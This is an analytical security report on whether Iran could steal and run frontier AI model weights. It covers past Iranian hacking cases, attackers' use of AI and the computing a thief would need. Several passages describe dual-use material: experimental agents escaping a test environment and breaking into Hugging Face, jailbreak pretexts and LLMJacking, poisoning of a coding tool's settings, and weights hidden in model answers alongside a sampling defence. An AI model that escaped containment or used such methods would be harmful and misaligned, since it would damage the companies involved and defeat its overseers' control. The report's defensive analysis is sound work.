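Rezakhah's trade was removing software locks like the one on PRODAS, and he and Golestaneh sold the service under the name Dongle Labs. The indictment doesn't explain how they unlocked PRODAS, or establish that they unlocked the version taken in October. Locked software is generally vulnerable because it has to run on the customer's computer. Someone with a copy can study it for as long as he likes and try to change the part that checks for the key.

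With confidential computing, the key to encrypted weights can stay inside the developer's hardware, so a thief who copies the files can't study them at home in the same way. The PRODAS case is therefore good evidence that Iranian hackers can get past ordinary copy protection, but weak evidence that they could get past well-designed encryption.

PRODAS was also much smaller than a frontier AI model, so its transfer would have given a defender little to notice. The indictment doesn't give its size, but customers downloaded it from a website in 2012, so it can't have been anywhere near a terabyte.

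The court issued arrest warrants for Ajily and Rezakhah, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Iranian Nationals Charged in Hacking of Vermont Software Company* (2017). The third man was arrested in 2013 and returned to Iran in a prisoner swap in 2016, according to RFE/RL.

### The 2020 charges over aerospace and satellite data

In September 2020 prosecutors in Virginia charged three Iranians with hacking aerospace and satellite companies between about July 2015 and February 2019. The prosecutors said one of the three belonged to the IRGC and the group worked on its behalf. The hackers allegedly kept a list of more than 1,800 accounts to attack, impersonated real people in the industry to persuade targets to open links that installed malware, and stole commercial information and intellectual property.

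This campaign is a closer parallel to the theft of an AI model than the PRODAS case is, because prosecutors alleged direct state involvement and the victims were technology companies that foreign spies had targeted for decades. The public account left out how much data the hackers took and whether it came from an isolated part of any network.

In the same week, prosecutors in New Jersey accused two other Iranians of stealing hundreds of terabytes from victims that included universities, a defence contractor and an aerospace company. They said the men acted sometimes for the Iranian government and sometimes for profit. If the figure is right, this theft was several times larger than Mabna's. But the announcement gave no figures for individual victims, so the total could consist of many modest thefts, as Mabna's did. The case adds to the evidence that Iranian hackers can handle large volumes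 of data, but it does not show that they can take a terabyte from one guarded place.

### The engineers accused of taking Google's chip secrets

An insider can skip the steps that hackers find hardest. In February 2026 US prosecutors charged three Silicon Valley engineers, Samaneh Ghandali, her husband Mohammadjavad Khosravi and her sister Soroor Ghandali, with stealing trade secrets from Google and other technology companies. The sisters had worked at Google, Soroor as an intern. The secrets concerned Google's Tensor processor for Pixel phones, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026).

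The table follows the allegations in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*.

| Date | Alleged event |
|---|---|
| Before August 2023 | Samaneh Ghandali sends hundreds of Google files to channels on an outside messaging platform, each bearing a defendant's first name |
| August 2023 | Google's security systems detect her activity and the company cuts off her access; she signs a statement that she shared nothing outside the company |
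| Following months | The couple photograph hundreds of screens showing secrets of Google and Khosravi's employer |
| December 2023 | She takes about 24 photographs of Khosravi's work screen the night before the couple fly to Iran, where one of her devices opens them |
| February 2026 | Prosecutors unseal the indictment and the FBI arrests all three |

Google told Fox Business, in *Silicon Valley engineers charged with stealing Google trade secrets*, that routine security monitoring had uncovered the alleged theft, but this came too late to stop the first transfers. Google logged transfers to outside services such as Telegram, but did not begin blocking uploads to Telegram from company laptops until 2025. Only the block would have been much use to a company trying to protect its model weights.

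The alleged switch to photographs would get around this kind of monitoring, because a phone camera doesn't touch the company's network. Photographs are practical for stealing design documents, where a few pages can contain the valuable idea, but far too slow for stealing a model's weights. If a screen shows 5,000 characters and each 8-bit parameter takes two characters to display, copying a model with one trillion parameters would require 400 million photographs. At one photograph per second, day and night, that would take almost 13 years. A single photograph could still harm an AI company by revealing a password or a description of a training technique.

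The Justice Department's announcement doesn't allege that the Iranian government directed the engineers. They are charged with theft of trade secrets and obstruction of justice, and the announcement mentions no count of *economic espionage*, the offence of stealing secrets to benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors brought that charge against a former Google engineer in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding*, but a judge later acquitted him of it, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The lack of an espionage charge here doesn't rule out a state role, because espionage is evidently hard to prove even when prosecutors believe it happened.

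The evidence for a state role is thin, however. Prosecutors say Khosravi once served in Iran's army, according to Antena 3's *Trei ingineri din Silicon Valley sunt acuzați de furtul secretelor comerciale*, which relays CNBC. But Iran conscripts young men, so a large share of Iranian men his age have served. Opening photographs during a trip to Iran does not show that anyone there received them. The defendants also allegedly put some of the files on work devices at their other employers, which would fit trying to advance their careers at least as well as spying.

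No verdict in the case had been publicly reported by late 2026. The last step scheduled in the announcement was a hearing on 20 February to settle who would represent the defendants. They are presumed innocent, and the case is not evidence against the many other engineers of Iranian origin in American technology companies.

### Could Iran use an insider to get weights?

Whether or not the engineers' case was a deliberate Iranian operation, it suggests what one might look like. An employee who can read the weights has an innocent explanation for accessing them, so his main problem is getting a terabyte out of the company. He could use a portable drive if the company allows them near the machines.

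But Iran would need an employee with access to the model weights. Two of the defendants worked at Google, but neither job is known to have involved the weights of its AI models. Khosravi applied to Google several times and was never hired, Bloomberg Law reports. A government that tried to place its own people in an AI company couldn't be sure that they would be hired, or that they would then join the small group with access.

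Recruiting someone who already has access would be faster. Iran could offer an employee money, or put pressure on one whose relatives live in Iran, as it has done to exiled journalists. RAND's experts thought bribery fairly feasible even for an OC3 operation. There is no public case of Iran using either method to obtain model weights, and an attempt is risky because an employee who refuses can report it. But one successful recruitment could gain Iran more than years of phishing, so its hacking record is probably least useful for judging this route.

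### Scoring the precedents

The table scores the cases against the six requirements for stealing and using weights. The scores are judgements based on the public accounts. "Hidden" means nobody noticed the intruder until the data had been stolen.

| Case | Entered a well-defended target | Hidden | Reached guarded files | Moved about 1 TB | Kept the theft secret | Could use the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
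| Mabna, universities | No | Mostly | No | Yes, from 322 universities together | No | Yes |
| HBO | Partly | Unclear | Partly | Only by the hackers' claim | No | Yes |
| Los Angeles transit | No | Yes, for days | Partly | Nearly, according to Gambit | No | Unclear |
| PRODAS | Probably not | Yes | Yes | No | No | Probably |
| Satellite companies | Partly | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No | Unclear |
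| Google engineers | Yes, as employees | Partly | Yes | No | No | Unclear |

A theft of weights would need one team to do every step at one company, so the best scores in each column can't be combined to show that Iran can do everything except keep a secret. Different people produced these results over more than a decade, against very different victims. Mabna's contractors were patient and stole a lot of data, but they never had to pass an internal barrier. Rezakhah got a protected program from a small company in a day, which doesn't show that he could have spent three months inside a large one.

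The column on secrecy is misleading in the other direction, because the table can include only thefts that were discovered. Judging by the PRODAS indictment, there may be others. Ajily was advertising a version of the program in January 2012, nine months before the break-in for which prosecutors charged him. It isn't clear from the indictment where he got it. He may have bought a pirated copy, or there may have been an earlier theft that nobody discovered.

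The lack of a case involving data that was both large and closely guarded may also reflect a lack of need. Until recently, few things were useful to a spy only as a complete terabyte. Individual pages of a navy's plans or a satellite company's designs are valuable on their own, so Iranian hackers could take the easy parts and leave the rest. They may never have needed to take a terabyte out of an isolated network, in which case it is impossible to tell from their record whether they would fail. Still, a team sent to steal model weights would have to do several difficult things together for the first time, against a company with unusually good reasons to watch for them.

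## Could AI hacking tools make up for the skills Iran lacks?

Iranian teams are good at getting into ordinary networks and staying there. They have been much worse at writing reliable code, crossing into isolated systems and keeping stolen material secret. AI models can now write programs, look for software flaws and run parts of an attack by themselves, so they might supply some of the skills an Iranian team lacks. So far Iranian hackers have mostly used AI to do familiar work faster. The tools are improving quickly, but they help more with breaking into a network than with stealing a terabyte of data unnoticed.

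### What have Iranian hackers used AI for?

Much of the evidence comes from AI companies that monitor their models for misuse. Google has published the most about APT42, the IRGC team known for winning its targets' trust. In November 2026, Google reported that the group was still using language models to gather intelligence and tailor how it approaches people, according to Ynet's *גוגל*, an Israeli news story in Hebrew.

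Press accounts of Google's September report differ on how far APT42 had gone in using AI. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) mentions only finding email addresses, researching targets and translating. Ynetnews' *Google* adds that the group used models to help develop attack infrastructure, and experimented with taking apart software licensing systems to get around corporate defences. SecurityWeek may have listed only the most common uses. The licensing work is more worrying than the translation, and it resembles the work of the hacker accused of stealing the PRODAS munitions software, whose business was breaking software copy protection.

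The table's additional details about Google's February report come from The Hacker News' *Google Reports State-Backed Hackers Using Gemini AI for Recon and Attack Support* (2026). The other cases come from *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict*, a study by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future.

| Team | Task | Kind of help | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
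| APT42 | Inventing a persona to suit a target's biography | Phishing | Google, from use of its Gemini model |
| APT42 | Writing a program that collects Google Maps data and another that manages SIM cards | Supporting software | Google, from use of Gemini |
| APT42 | Studying a published exploit for a known flaw in WinRAR, a file-compression program | Intrusion | Google, from use of Gemini |
| Storm-0817 | Translating LinkedIn profiles into Persian | Research on targets | OpenAI, from use of ChatGPT |
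| CyberAv3ngers | Researching industrial controllers | Research for an intrusion | OpenAI, from use of ChatGPT |
| MuddyWater | Writing parts of a backdoor | Intrusion | Group-IB, from emojis in the code |
| Nimbus Manticore | Developing a backdoor | Intrusion | Check Point, from coding patterns |
| Ababil of Minab | Refining a script that lists and deletes databases | Destruction | Recorded Future, relaying other reports |

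The evidence for AI-written malware is mostly indirect. Group-IB found emojis in messages left in MuddyWater's code, where human programmers rarely use them. This is reasonable evidence that a model helped write the program, but it doesn't show how much the model wrote or whether the team could have managed without it.

Another case suggests that AI does not replace expertise. In January 2026 the security company HarfangLab described a campaign against Iranian human rights groups by hackers who resembled an IRGC-aligned team. The hackers had used AI to build their malware quickly, but HarfangLab concluded that this "could not compensate for an apparent hasty integration and lack of deep technical understanding".

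Recorded Future similarly thinks AI almost certainly improved Iranian cyber operations overall in the first half of 2026, but "has not fundamentally shifted" what Iran can do. OpenAI (2025) described attackers in general as adding AI to "old playbooks to move faster". It also said they hadn't gained novel offensive capability from its models, though it has an interest in saying this about its own product.

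Developers also see only part of the activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages. No developer can watch someone run a downloaded model on their own computers. Some of the known Iranian cases don't involve hacking. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes a likely Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to write batches of political comments for social media. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two Chinese campaigns and no Iranian one, but Iranian hackers may have been using other models.

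Google (2026) said in February that it had not observed direct attacks by state hacking groups on frontier models or generative AI products. That is mildly reassuring about theft, though Google may have missed some attacks.

### What can AI systems do in tests and in real attacks?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on a simulated network where a full attack takes 32 steps. It reported in April and May 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version did so in 6 of 10. With only ten attempts each, some of the improvement could be luck, but three complete attacks show that a model can connect many stages of an intrusion.

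If every step were equally hard and the model had one try at each, a 60% success rate over 32 steps would mean about 98% at each step. An attack twice as long would then succeed 36% of the time. Stealing weights would probably take extra steps, such as crossing into isolated storage, and these are likely to be harder than the average step in the test.

The simulated network also has weaker defences than a leading AI company, and the scores count completed attacks, whether or not a real defender would have noticed them. If each step had a 2% chance of alerting someone, a 32-step attack would go unnoticed only about half the time, even if the model made no technical mistakes.

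Real attacks suggest that the tests are not wildly misleading about AI's ability to break in. Google's November report describes exploit_agent, a system that watches for updates to popular web software and compares the code before and after each one to find the flaw that the update fixed. It then writes an attack and runs it against sites that haven't installed the update. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* says this was the first time Google had found attackers automating both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws without human involvement. The operators, who apparently spoke Russian, targeted French media, entertainment and education websites, which are much easier to break into than a frontier AI developer.

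AI can also speed up an attack after the intruder is inside. SecurityWeek reported that a criminal group called TeamPCP used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in less than six hours. In May, Google reported the first case it had found of an attacker with an exploit, probably developed with AI's help, for an unknown flaw. Google's own discovery of the flaw may have prevented a large attack.

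The most relevant incident for an AI company was an accident. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI's experimental agents escaped a test environment and used exposed credentials and software flaws to get into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that stores other developers' models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later counted about 700 agents that joined the attack. But Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days, before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents, so the agents were much better at getting in than at staying hidden. They also used OpenAI's models and computing power, which an Iranian team would not have.

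### Could Iran get good enough tools?

The argument that AI will make up for Iran's weaknesses goes as follows:

1. Models that are good at hacking become available for anyone to download.
2. Iran runs such models or rents access to them.
3. The models supply the skills its teams lack.
4. Iran can then carry out a theft that is beyond it today.

There is good evidence that capable models become downloadable fairly soon. In July 2026 AISI put two leading Chinese open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. If the same gap applied to the 32-step attack, downloadable models would have matched Mythos Preview's April result between about August and November 2026. This is only a rough guess, because a model that does well on short tasks can still fail partway through a long attack. Still, the gap suggests that restricting the strongest models delays attackers by months rather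 than years.

Attackers also look for ways around the restrictions. Some tell a model that they are security researchers or contestants in a hacking competition, though Google's Steve Miller told The Hacker News that this does not always work. Others steal access to better models and resell it through underground services, a practice called *LLMJacking*, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. NTN24 reports that some victims' bills have exceeded $100,000 for a single day. A Chinese espionage group has installed open models inside its victims' cloud systems, which gives it free computing power and lets it avoid some of the controls on commercial services.

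Getting a capable AI hacking tool is probably not the hard part for Iran. Iranian teams already hijack cloud accounts and rent servers under false names, so they could plausibly run such a tool that way, whatever hardware Iran has at home.

But a delay of several months still helps an AI company defend itself. A developer can use its newest model to search its own systems for flaws before attackers have anything comparable. Google already uses one AI agent, Big Sleep, to find unknown flaws and another, CodeMender, to repair faulty code. If a developer fixes everything that a model from six months ago could find, an attacker using that older model loses much of their advantage. The developer has to apply the fixes promptly, though, and cover its suppliers' systems too.

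AI tools also give attackers new targets. North Korean hackers altered a settings file for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so that starting the program downloaded a backdoor, according to Hindustan Times. TeamPCP hid text about biological and nuclear weapons in its malicious code so that AI scanners might refuse to process the file. These tricks are a particular danger to AI companies, which use such tools heavily.

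### Which missing skills could AI supply?

AI would probably help most with code. A current model would have a good chance of catching a mistake like the missing backslash in the encryptor used against Albania. AI can also speed up research. The security company CloudSEK, cited by Recorded Future, says an attacker can now compile a list of reachable American industrial devices with known default passwords in under five minutes.

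Automation would also make Iranian hackers better at exploiting flaws that victims haven't yet fixed, which they already do often. Until recently, a well-run company that installed updates within days was fairly safe. If attackers can turn an update into a working exploit almost at once, Iranian teams might get into companies that used to patch too quickly for them. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, says attackers are mostly still using known weaknesses, "just with much greater speed and scale".

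It is less clear that AI would give Iran a supply of unknown flaws, which are more useful against a company that updates quickly. NTN24 says that attackers exploited an average of 8 unknown flaws a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, before a jump to 22 in August. The August figure may be an early sign of AI-assisted discovery, but one month is weak evidence, and the totals cover all attackers. Google's May 2026 report said groups linked to China and North Korea showed significant interest in using AI to find flaws, according to Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling*. The best evidence from February of Iranian interest is APT42's research on a WinRAR flaw that was already public.

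It is harder to judge whether AI would help hackers cross into an isolated network. Lemon Sandstorm spent well over a year inside a victim's network and, as far as investigators could tell, never reached the restricted part. An AI agent could map the same network faster and try more routes, but it would still need a route to exist, such as a badly configured machine or a flaw in the software that connects the two sides. A leading developer can use the same kind of agent to find and close many of those routes.

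### Would AI help a thief stay hidden and move the files?

Google found that current AI hacking tools favour speed over stealth and leave recognisable traces, which makes them easier to detect, though it expects them to become stealthier as models improve. An agent that tries a hundred passwords in a minute may suit a criminal who wants to rob many companies and doesn't mind failing at some, but not someone who has to stay inside one AI company for weeks.

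AI may be better at hiding who carried out an attack than at hiding the attack itself. Analysts have often identified Iranian teams by their working hours and programming habits. AI agents can work at any hour, and a model can write code in a style that doesn't point to any team. This could help Iran avoid retaliation after a theft, but it doesn't help Iran get the files out.

Moving a terabyte takes the same time whether a person or an AI agent directs the transfer. An agent could spread the transfer over many routes and match it to normal traffic, which might defeat an alarm based only on the total amount of data sent. It couldn't exceed a limit that the hardware enforces unless it found a flaw in that limit.

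A more elaborate method would be to hide pieces of the weights in a model's ordinary answers. QOSHE's *America's Endangered AI* (2026), a republished Foreign Affairs essay, describes research at Harvard and Stanford on a defence in which the company reruns a small sample of requests on a trusted, isolated system and checks whether the answers match. Even a small sample is effective because the files are so large. If each answer carried 3 kilobytes of stolen data, a terabyte would need about 333 million answers. A company that checked one answer in a thousand would examine more than 300,000 of those, and catching just one would be enough to start an investigation.

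According to the same essay, Anthropic reportedly requires several authorised employees, each with a separate key, to approve access to its most sensitive weights. AI could help an attacker write convincing messages to all of them. But the attacker would have to deceive or compromise several people without any of them raising the alarm. That is much harder than fooling one person out of a hundred thousand, which was all Mabna's hackers needed to do.

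AI also can't make people careful with what they steal. The operators behind the Los Angeles transit theft left victims' files on a server that anyone could open. A model might have warned them to set a password, but they didn't need AI to know that they should.

### Do weaker states gain the most?

Analysts disagree about how much AI matters for Iran. Recorded Future argues that Iran's strength does not depend on having the most advanced AI, because it can frighten and harm its opponents with phishing, wipers, leaks and propaganda. The company thinks AI has helped Iran most with propaganda. This argument is convincing about Iran as a general threat, but it applies much less to stealing model weights, which requires abilities that Iran's usual methods do not.

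Others expect weaker attackers to gain more than strong ones. Nevo's warning about less well-resourced attackers supports this view, and SecurityWeek says AI lets them work at a scale usually associated with state groups. The argument is plausible because a model can replace labour and common technical knowledge, and a top intelligence agency already has plenty of both. On RAND's scale, a state-level (OC4) operation has about ninety more people than a criminal-level (OC3) one, and cheap AI agents could do much of the work of those extra people.

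AI agents could not replace an OC4 operation's spies, physical operations or access to intercepted communications. Iran has some of these resources, so its hackers might gain more from AI than a criminal gang would. Stronger states are adopting the same tools, though. Anthropic said Chinese operators had used its models against about 30 organisations in 2025 with little human intervention, and no comparable Iranian operation is publicly known.

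AI hacking tools may help Iran steal weights mainly by letting it search more widely for a copy. RAND's experts thought it much more feasible for an OC4 operation than for an OC3 one to find a less secure copy of the data. AI agents could check hundreds of suppliers, cloud accounts and research partners for an unprotected copy. An AI company that guards its main servers very well would still be exposed if a partner kept the same files where an ordinary Iranian team could reach them.

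## Would stolen weights be useful to Iran?

Iran could probably run one copy of a stolen frontier model, and perhaps several. That would help a hacking unit or an intelligence service, but would be far too little for a national AI service.

### What does it take to run one copy?

Running a large AI model mainly requires memory. The chips used, called GPUs or accelerators, calculate with weights held in fast memory attached to each chip. Today's data-centre chips each hold much less than a terabyte, so whoever runs the model has to split it across several chips connected by very fast links. The chips also need spare memory for each conversation the model is working on.

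The table shows this calculation for a model with 1 TB of weights. The prices cover only the chips and are rough assumptions, since sellers rarely publish them. The last column assumes a long conversation takes up 5 GB. The chip counts are multiples of eight because servers usually hold eight chips.

| Nvidia chip | Memory per chip | Chips for one copy | Assumed cost of the chips | Memory left over | Long conversations at once |
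|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 80 GB | 16 | $240,000 | 280 GB | 56 |
| H200 (2024) | 141 GB | 8 | $280,000 | 128 GB | 25 |
| B300 (2025) | 288 GB | 8 | $400,000 | 1,304 GB | 260 |

The conversation counts are upper limits, because the software needs some of the spare memory and answers slow down as more people use the model. People who chat with a model spend most of their time reading and typing. If each user is waiting for an answer 5% of the time, eight H200s running 25 conversations at once could serve about 500 users. AI agents work without pauses, so the same chips would support only about 25 of them.

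The other requirements are modest. Eight H200s and their server draw roughly 10 kilowatts, or perhaps 15 with cooling, which a diesel generator could supply. Free software for running large models is easy to download, though the thief's engineers would have to adapt it to the stolen model's architecture. Banerjee writes in the short essay *Why Steal Model Weights?* that weights reveal the architecture but not much else about how the developer built the model. A few experienced engineers could probably adapt the software.

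Training a model takes far more computing than running it. The rule of thumb is about six calculations for each active parameter and each *token*, a word or part of a word, in the training text. Mistral Large 4 uses about 52 billion parameters at a time. If its developer trained it on 30 trillion tokens, which is a guess, training would have taken 6 × 52 billion × 30 trillion, or about 9.4 × 10²⁴ calculations. Eight H200s that each did 400 trillion useful calculations per second would need 93 years. Ten thousand would need 27 days, but at $35,000 each they would cost $350 million. Failed experiments, data and staff would add to the cost, and the leading American models probably took considerably more computing.

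### What computing does Iran have?

Iran wants to be among the world's top ten AI powers by 2032, but it has put little money into this. The National's *Smart drones and smuggled chips* (2025) reports that early statements mentioned $20 billion, but the government had earmarked only $115 million. The $115 million figure may come from a January 2025 decision by Iran's National Development Fund. According to Recorded Future's *Iran's AI Ambitions* (2025), the fund agreed to provide $15.6 million for AI projects and another $100 million in loans. Other reported AI budgets range from $50 million to about $100 million, and Recorded Future calls the documentation opaque.

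The National reports that Iranian buyers have paid three times the world price for AI chips on grey markets. At that price, ten thousand H200s would cost over $1 billion, about nine times Iran's earmarked AI budget. Eight H200s would cost $840,000, less than 1% of the budget. So that budget rules out training a frontier model but not running a stolen one.

Iranian officials have been vague about how many chips they have. Hossein Afshin, the vice-president for science, said in April 2025 that the government had bought GPUs in large quantities, according to the Iranian news agency Mehr, but he did not say how many or which model. Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September* reports his later promise to bring them all online that autumn.

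The newspaper Al-Araby Al-Jadeed (2026) gives the most specific figure for Iran's AI computing, about 10 petaflops, with plans for 300 to 400 in 2026. One petaflop is a quadrillion (10¹⁵) calculations per second. But a chip does rough calculations much faster than precise ones, and the article doesn't give the precision. An A100 chip does about 312 trillion calculations a second at the 16-bit precision common in AI, and under 10 trillion at the 64-bit precision common in scientific computing. Ten petaflops could therefore mean about 32 A100s or more than 1,000. Even 32 could hold two copies of a 1 TB model if they weren't needed for other work.

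Some organisations in Iran need AI models that are hosted inside the country. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed reported that 50 to 60 organisations were using the national AI platform at Sharif University in Tehran by January 2026. The university's representative said that internet shutdowns had sent so many new customers to the platform that it was close to its limit. It hosts more than 20 language models, including versions of Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek, so Iran has engineers who can run other people's models. It is unclear whether they have run one as large as a terabyte, because all three families include small versions.

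In April 2026 an attack damaged the national AI platform's building, and Iran's first vice-president said the attackers had used a bunker-busting bomb. Officials later said the software had survived and private companies would help restore the computing capacity, according to Tehran Times' *National AI platform to be redeveloped*. This suggests the platform lost a good deal of hardware, but no public count exists. A single server with eight chips would be much easier to hide, since it could run in an ordinary office building.

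### Could Iran get more chips, or rent them?

Smugglers have supplied Iran with computing hardware for years. Simorgh, a supercomputer that Iran unveiled in 2021, contained US chips that must have come through the black market, according to Data Center Dynamics. State media said it had a performance of 1 petaflop and cost about $4.5 million, HPCwire (2021) reported, while Diario Las Américas' *La IA iraní bajo las bombas* gives its performance as 0.56 petaflops. Simorgh is too small and old to help much with a frontier model.

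Mohammed Soliman, a technology expert at the Middle East Institute, told The National that Iran can smuggle "small batches of legacy chips" but will never come close to Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates (UAE). He is probably right about building a national AI industry, but a small batch of old chips is enough to run a stolen model, and sixteen A100s fit in two servers.

The war has made smuggling harder. Much of the foreign equipment for Iran's military industry used to arrive through the UAE. In *Preventing Iran's Military Reconstitution*, CSIS expects that route to close and considers Pakistan, the Caspian Sea and direct purchases from China the most likely substitutes. In May 2026 the US government described a network that had posed as American companies online, received equipment through intermediaries in Dubai and smuggled it into Iran, according to Dawn's *US sanctions Iranian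 buyers of military technology* (2026). The goods named were test and security equipment, not AI chips, but smugglers could move a server the same way.

Iran could also rent chips abroad. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, eight would cost about $210,000 a year. Amazon, Google and Microsoft block Iranian customers from their clouds, so Iran would have to use a front company, a hijacked account or a less careful provider. Its hackers have used front companies and hijacked accounts for other purposes, but there is very little public evidence on whether Iran rents AI chips this way. Renting would put the stolen weights on someone else's computers, where the provider or an intelligence agency might find them.

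Power cuts and internet shutdowns would be less of a problem than they first seem. Soliman says Iran lacks the stable electricity and cooling that large data centres require, which is a serious obstacle to training. But running one copy of a model takes only about as much power as a dozen American homes, and it needs no internet connection once the files have arrived. Iran designed its national platform to keep working on a domestic network when the country is cut off from the global internet, and a stolen model could run the same way. A shutdown might delay the files' arrival in Iran, but a courier could bring them on a portable drive.

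### Why might Iran want the weights?

The table lists the main reasons a state might have. The last column is a judgement.

| Reason | AI chips needed | Does the theft have to stay secret? | Fit with Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking and spying | One copy or a few | Preferably | Good |
| Use without monitoring | One copy | Preferably | Good |
| Weapons-related help | One copy | Preferably | Moderate |
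| Speeding up AI research | Thousands | Preferably | Poor |
| Sale to another state | None | Yes, if the buyer wants it secret | Moderate |
| Bargaining | None | No | Poor |
| Publication | None | Only until the release | Good |

Recorded Future lists cyber attacks first among the four areas of national security in which Iran wants to use AI. The others are influence operations, military and intelligence systems, and domestic repression. One copy of a model could do a lot of intelligence work, such as watching hijacked mailboxes and picking out the valuable ones, which APT35 has employed a team to do. Reading a token takes about two calculations per active parameter, so eight H200s running a model like Mistral Large 4 could in theory read about 30,000 tokens per second. If an average email has 500 tokens, that is about 5 million emails a day. Real systems would manage less, but even a tenth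 of that is far more than a team of analysts could read.

A private copy would let Iranian hackers avoid the monitoring that has let OpenAI and Google catch them. It would also protect them from losing access, which is a real risk for foreign users. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now* (Balents, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its most capable models. Iran could get the same privacy from an open-weight model, so theft is worthwhile only if the stolen model is much better. That advantage might last only months.

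**Weapons.** Banerjee lists weapons development among the ways a thief could misuse a model after removing its refusals. The benefit to Iran is hard to judge. Iran's nuclear and missile specialists would gain less from a model's general knowledge than an amateur would. But Israel has killed several of Iran's nuclear scientists, and a model might help less experienced engineers replace them. A stolen model would do little for the drones and missiles in which Iran's military has used AI most, because a terabyte-sized language model can't run on a drone.

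Banerjee thinks an unreleased model would be most valuable to a country that could use it to speed up its own AI research. Iran doesn't have the computing power to run many experiments, so it would gain much less from a stolen model in this way than China would.

**Sale and bargaining.** Banerjee suggests that another country racing to build the most advanced AI might pay $100 million or more for frontier weights, but he doubts that they are worth much when open models are only a little behind. Countries that could afford the weights may also prefer to steal a copy themselves. Still, $100 million would be close to Iran's whole earmarked AI budget, so a sale is plausible, especially by a contractor. Ransom makes less sense because a developer that paid couldn't check that Iran had deleted every copy.

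Publishing a stolen model would fit Iran's practice of hacking and leaking, and Iran wouldn't need chips to run it because the people who downloaded it would use their own. Banerjee thinks states are unlikely to do this because being known to have stolen a frontier model from the United States would hurt them diplomatically. That is a good argument for most governments, but it is weaker for Iran, which the United States has already bombed and blockaded.

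Publishing the weights would also be more convincing than Handala's usual claims, because outsiders could run the model and see how good it was. The developer could confirm privately whether the model was its own, for example by entering a secret phrase it had trained the model to respond to, a method Banerjee describes.

Iran's best reasons to steal weights are therefore to use the model for hacking, to use it without being monitored, and to publish it. The first two favour keeping the theft secret, while publication would reveal it. Different parts of the Iranian state might disagree about whether to keep the model secret or publish it. Iran could also use the model secretly until it is out of date and then publish it, although an old model would cause less embarrassment.

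### Why did Iran attack data centres?

Iran's most visible actions towards AI infrastructure have been attacks. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI. The attacks interrupted banking, payments and other online services. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the research group Uptime Institute called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies.

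An Iranian news agency then published a list of what the IRGC considered legitimate targets, including the offices and infrastructure of Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nvidia. In April, after the United States threatened Iranian power stations and bridges, Iranian officials threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi meant to hold 500,000 Nvidia chips, according to ServerNews' *Иран угрожал США уничтожением ИИ ЦОД OpenAI Stargate в ОАЭ*. The IRGC also claimed to have hit an Oracle site, but Oracle has not confirmed this.

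In July, Iran struck Amazon's site in Bahrain again. Iran said Amazon provided cloud services for US military intelligence, according to WTOP News' *Los centros de datos de IA se han convertido en blancos fáciles* (2026), a Spanish version of a CNN report. By then, Iran and the United States had between them attacked at least five data centres in the region, including one in Iran.

The threats continued after the heaviest fighting. On 30 November 2026, CNN published an interview in which Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened US-owned AI data centres in the region if the war resumed. According to CircleID's *Iran Threatens US-Owned Data Centers in the Middle East if War Resumes*, he said, "The heart of the US economy is now right under our feet." He predicted a crisis worse than 1929. Gulf News' *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an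 economic nightmare* points out that he offered no evidence for this, and that about half the world's data centre market is expected to be in the United States by 2030.

### Would Iran rather destroy AI than acquire it?

There is some evidence that Iran wants to deny AI to its rivals. In October, Iran's parliamentary speaker, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, told governments and investors in the region to give no finance, shares, land or energy to AI companies that help military attacks, according to ABNA's *Qalibaf*. Iran's strikes have also had some of this effect. Six people told Reuters in September that the UAE is revising its plans for the 5-gigawatt Stargate campus (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). It now intends to build a network of smaller, hardened sites (Stan, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, 2026).

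But RUSI suggests three other reasons for the attacks: to impose costs on the Gulf states and American companies, to affect military systems that might use the data centres, and to disrupt daily life. All three would make sense even if Iran had no interest in AI. RUSI also thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli military used the sites it hit. Iran also attacked its neighbours' refineries, oil exports and tourist attractions in the same war, so data centres were one kind of expensive target among several.

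The war also made these attacks unusually easy. The Gulf sites are large, fixed and within range of Iranian drones, while the main offices and data centres of American AI companies are out of range. A drone attack takes hours and shows results at once, whereas stealing weights could take months and might fail. A government under bombardment would probably choose drone attacks even if it badly wanted the weights.

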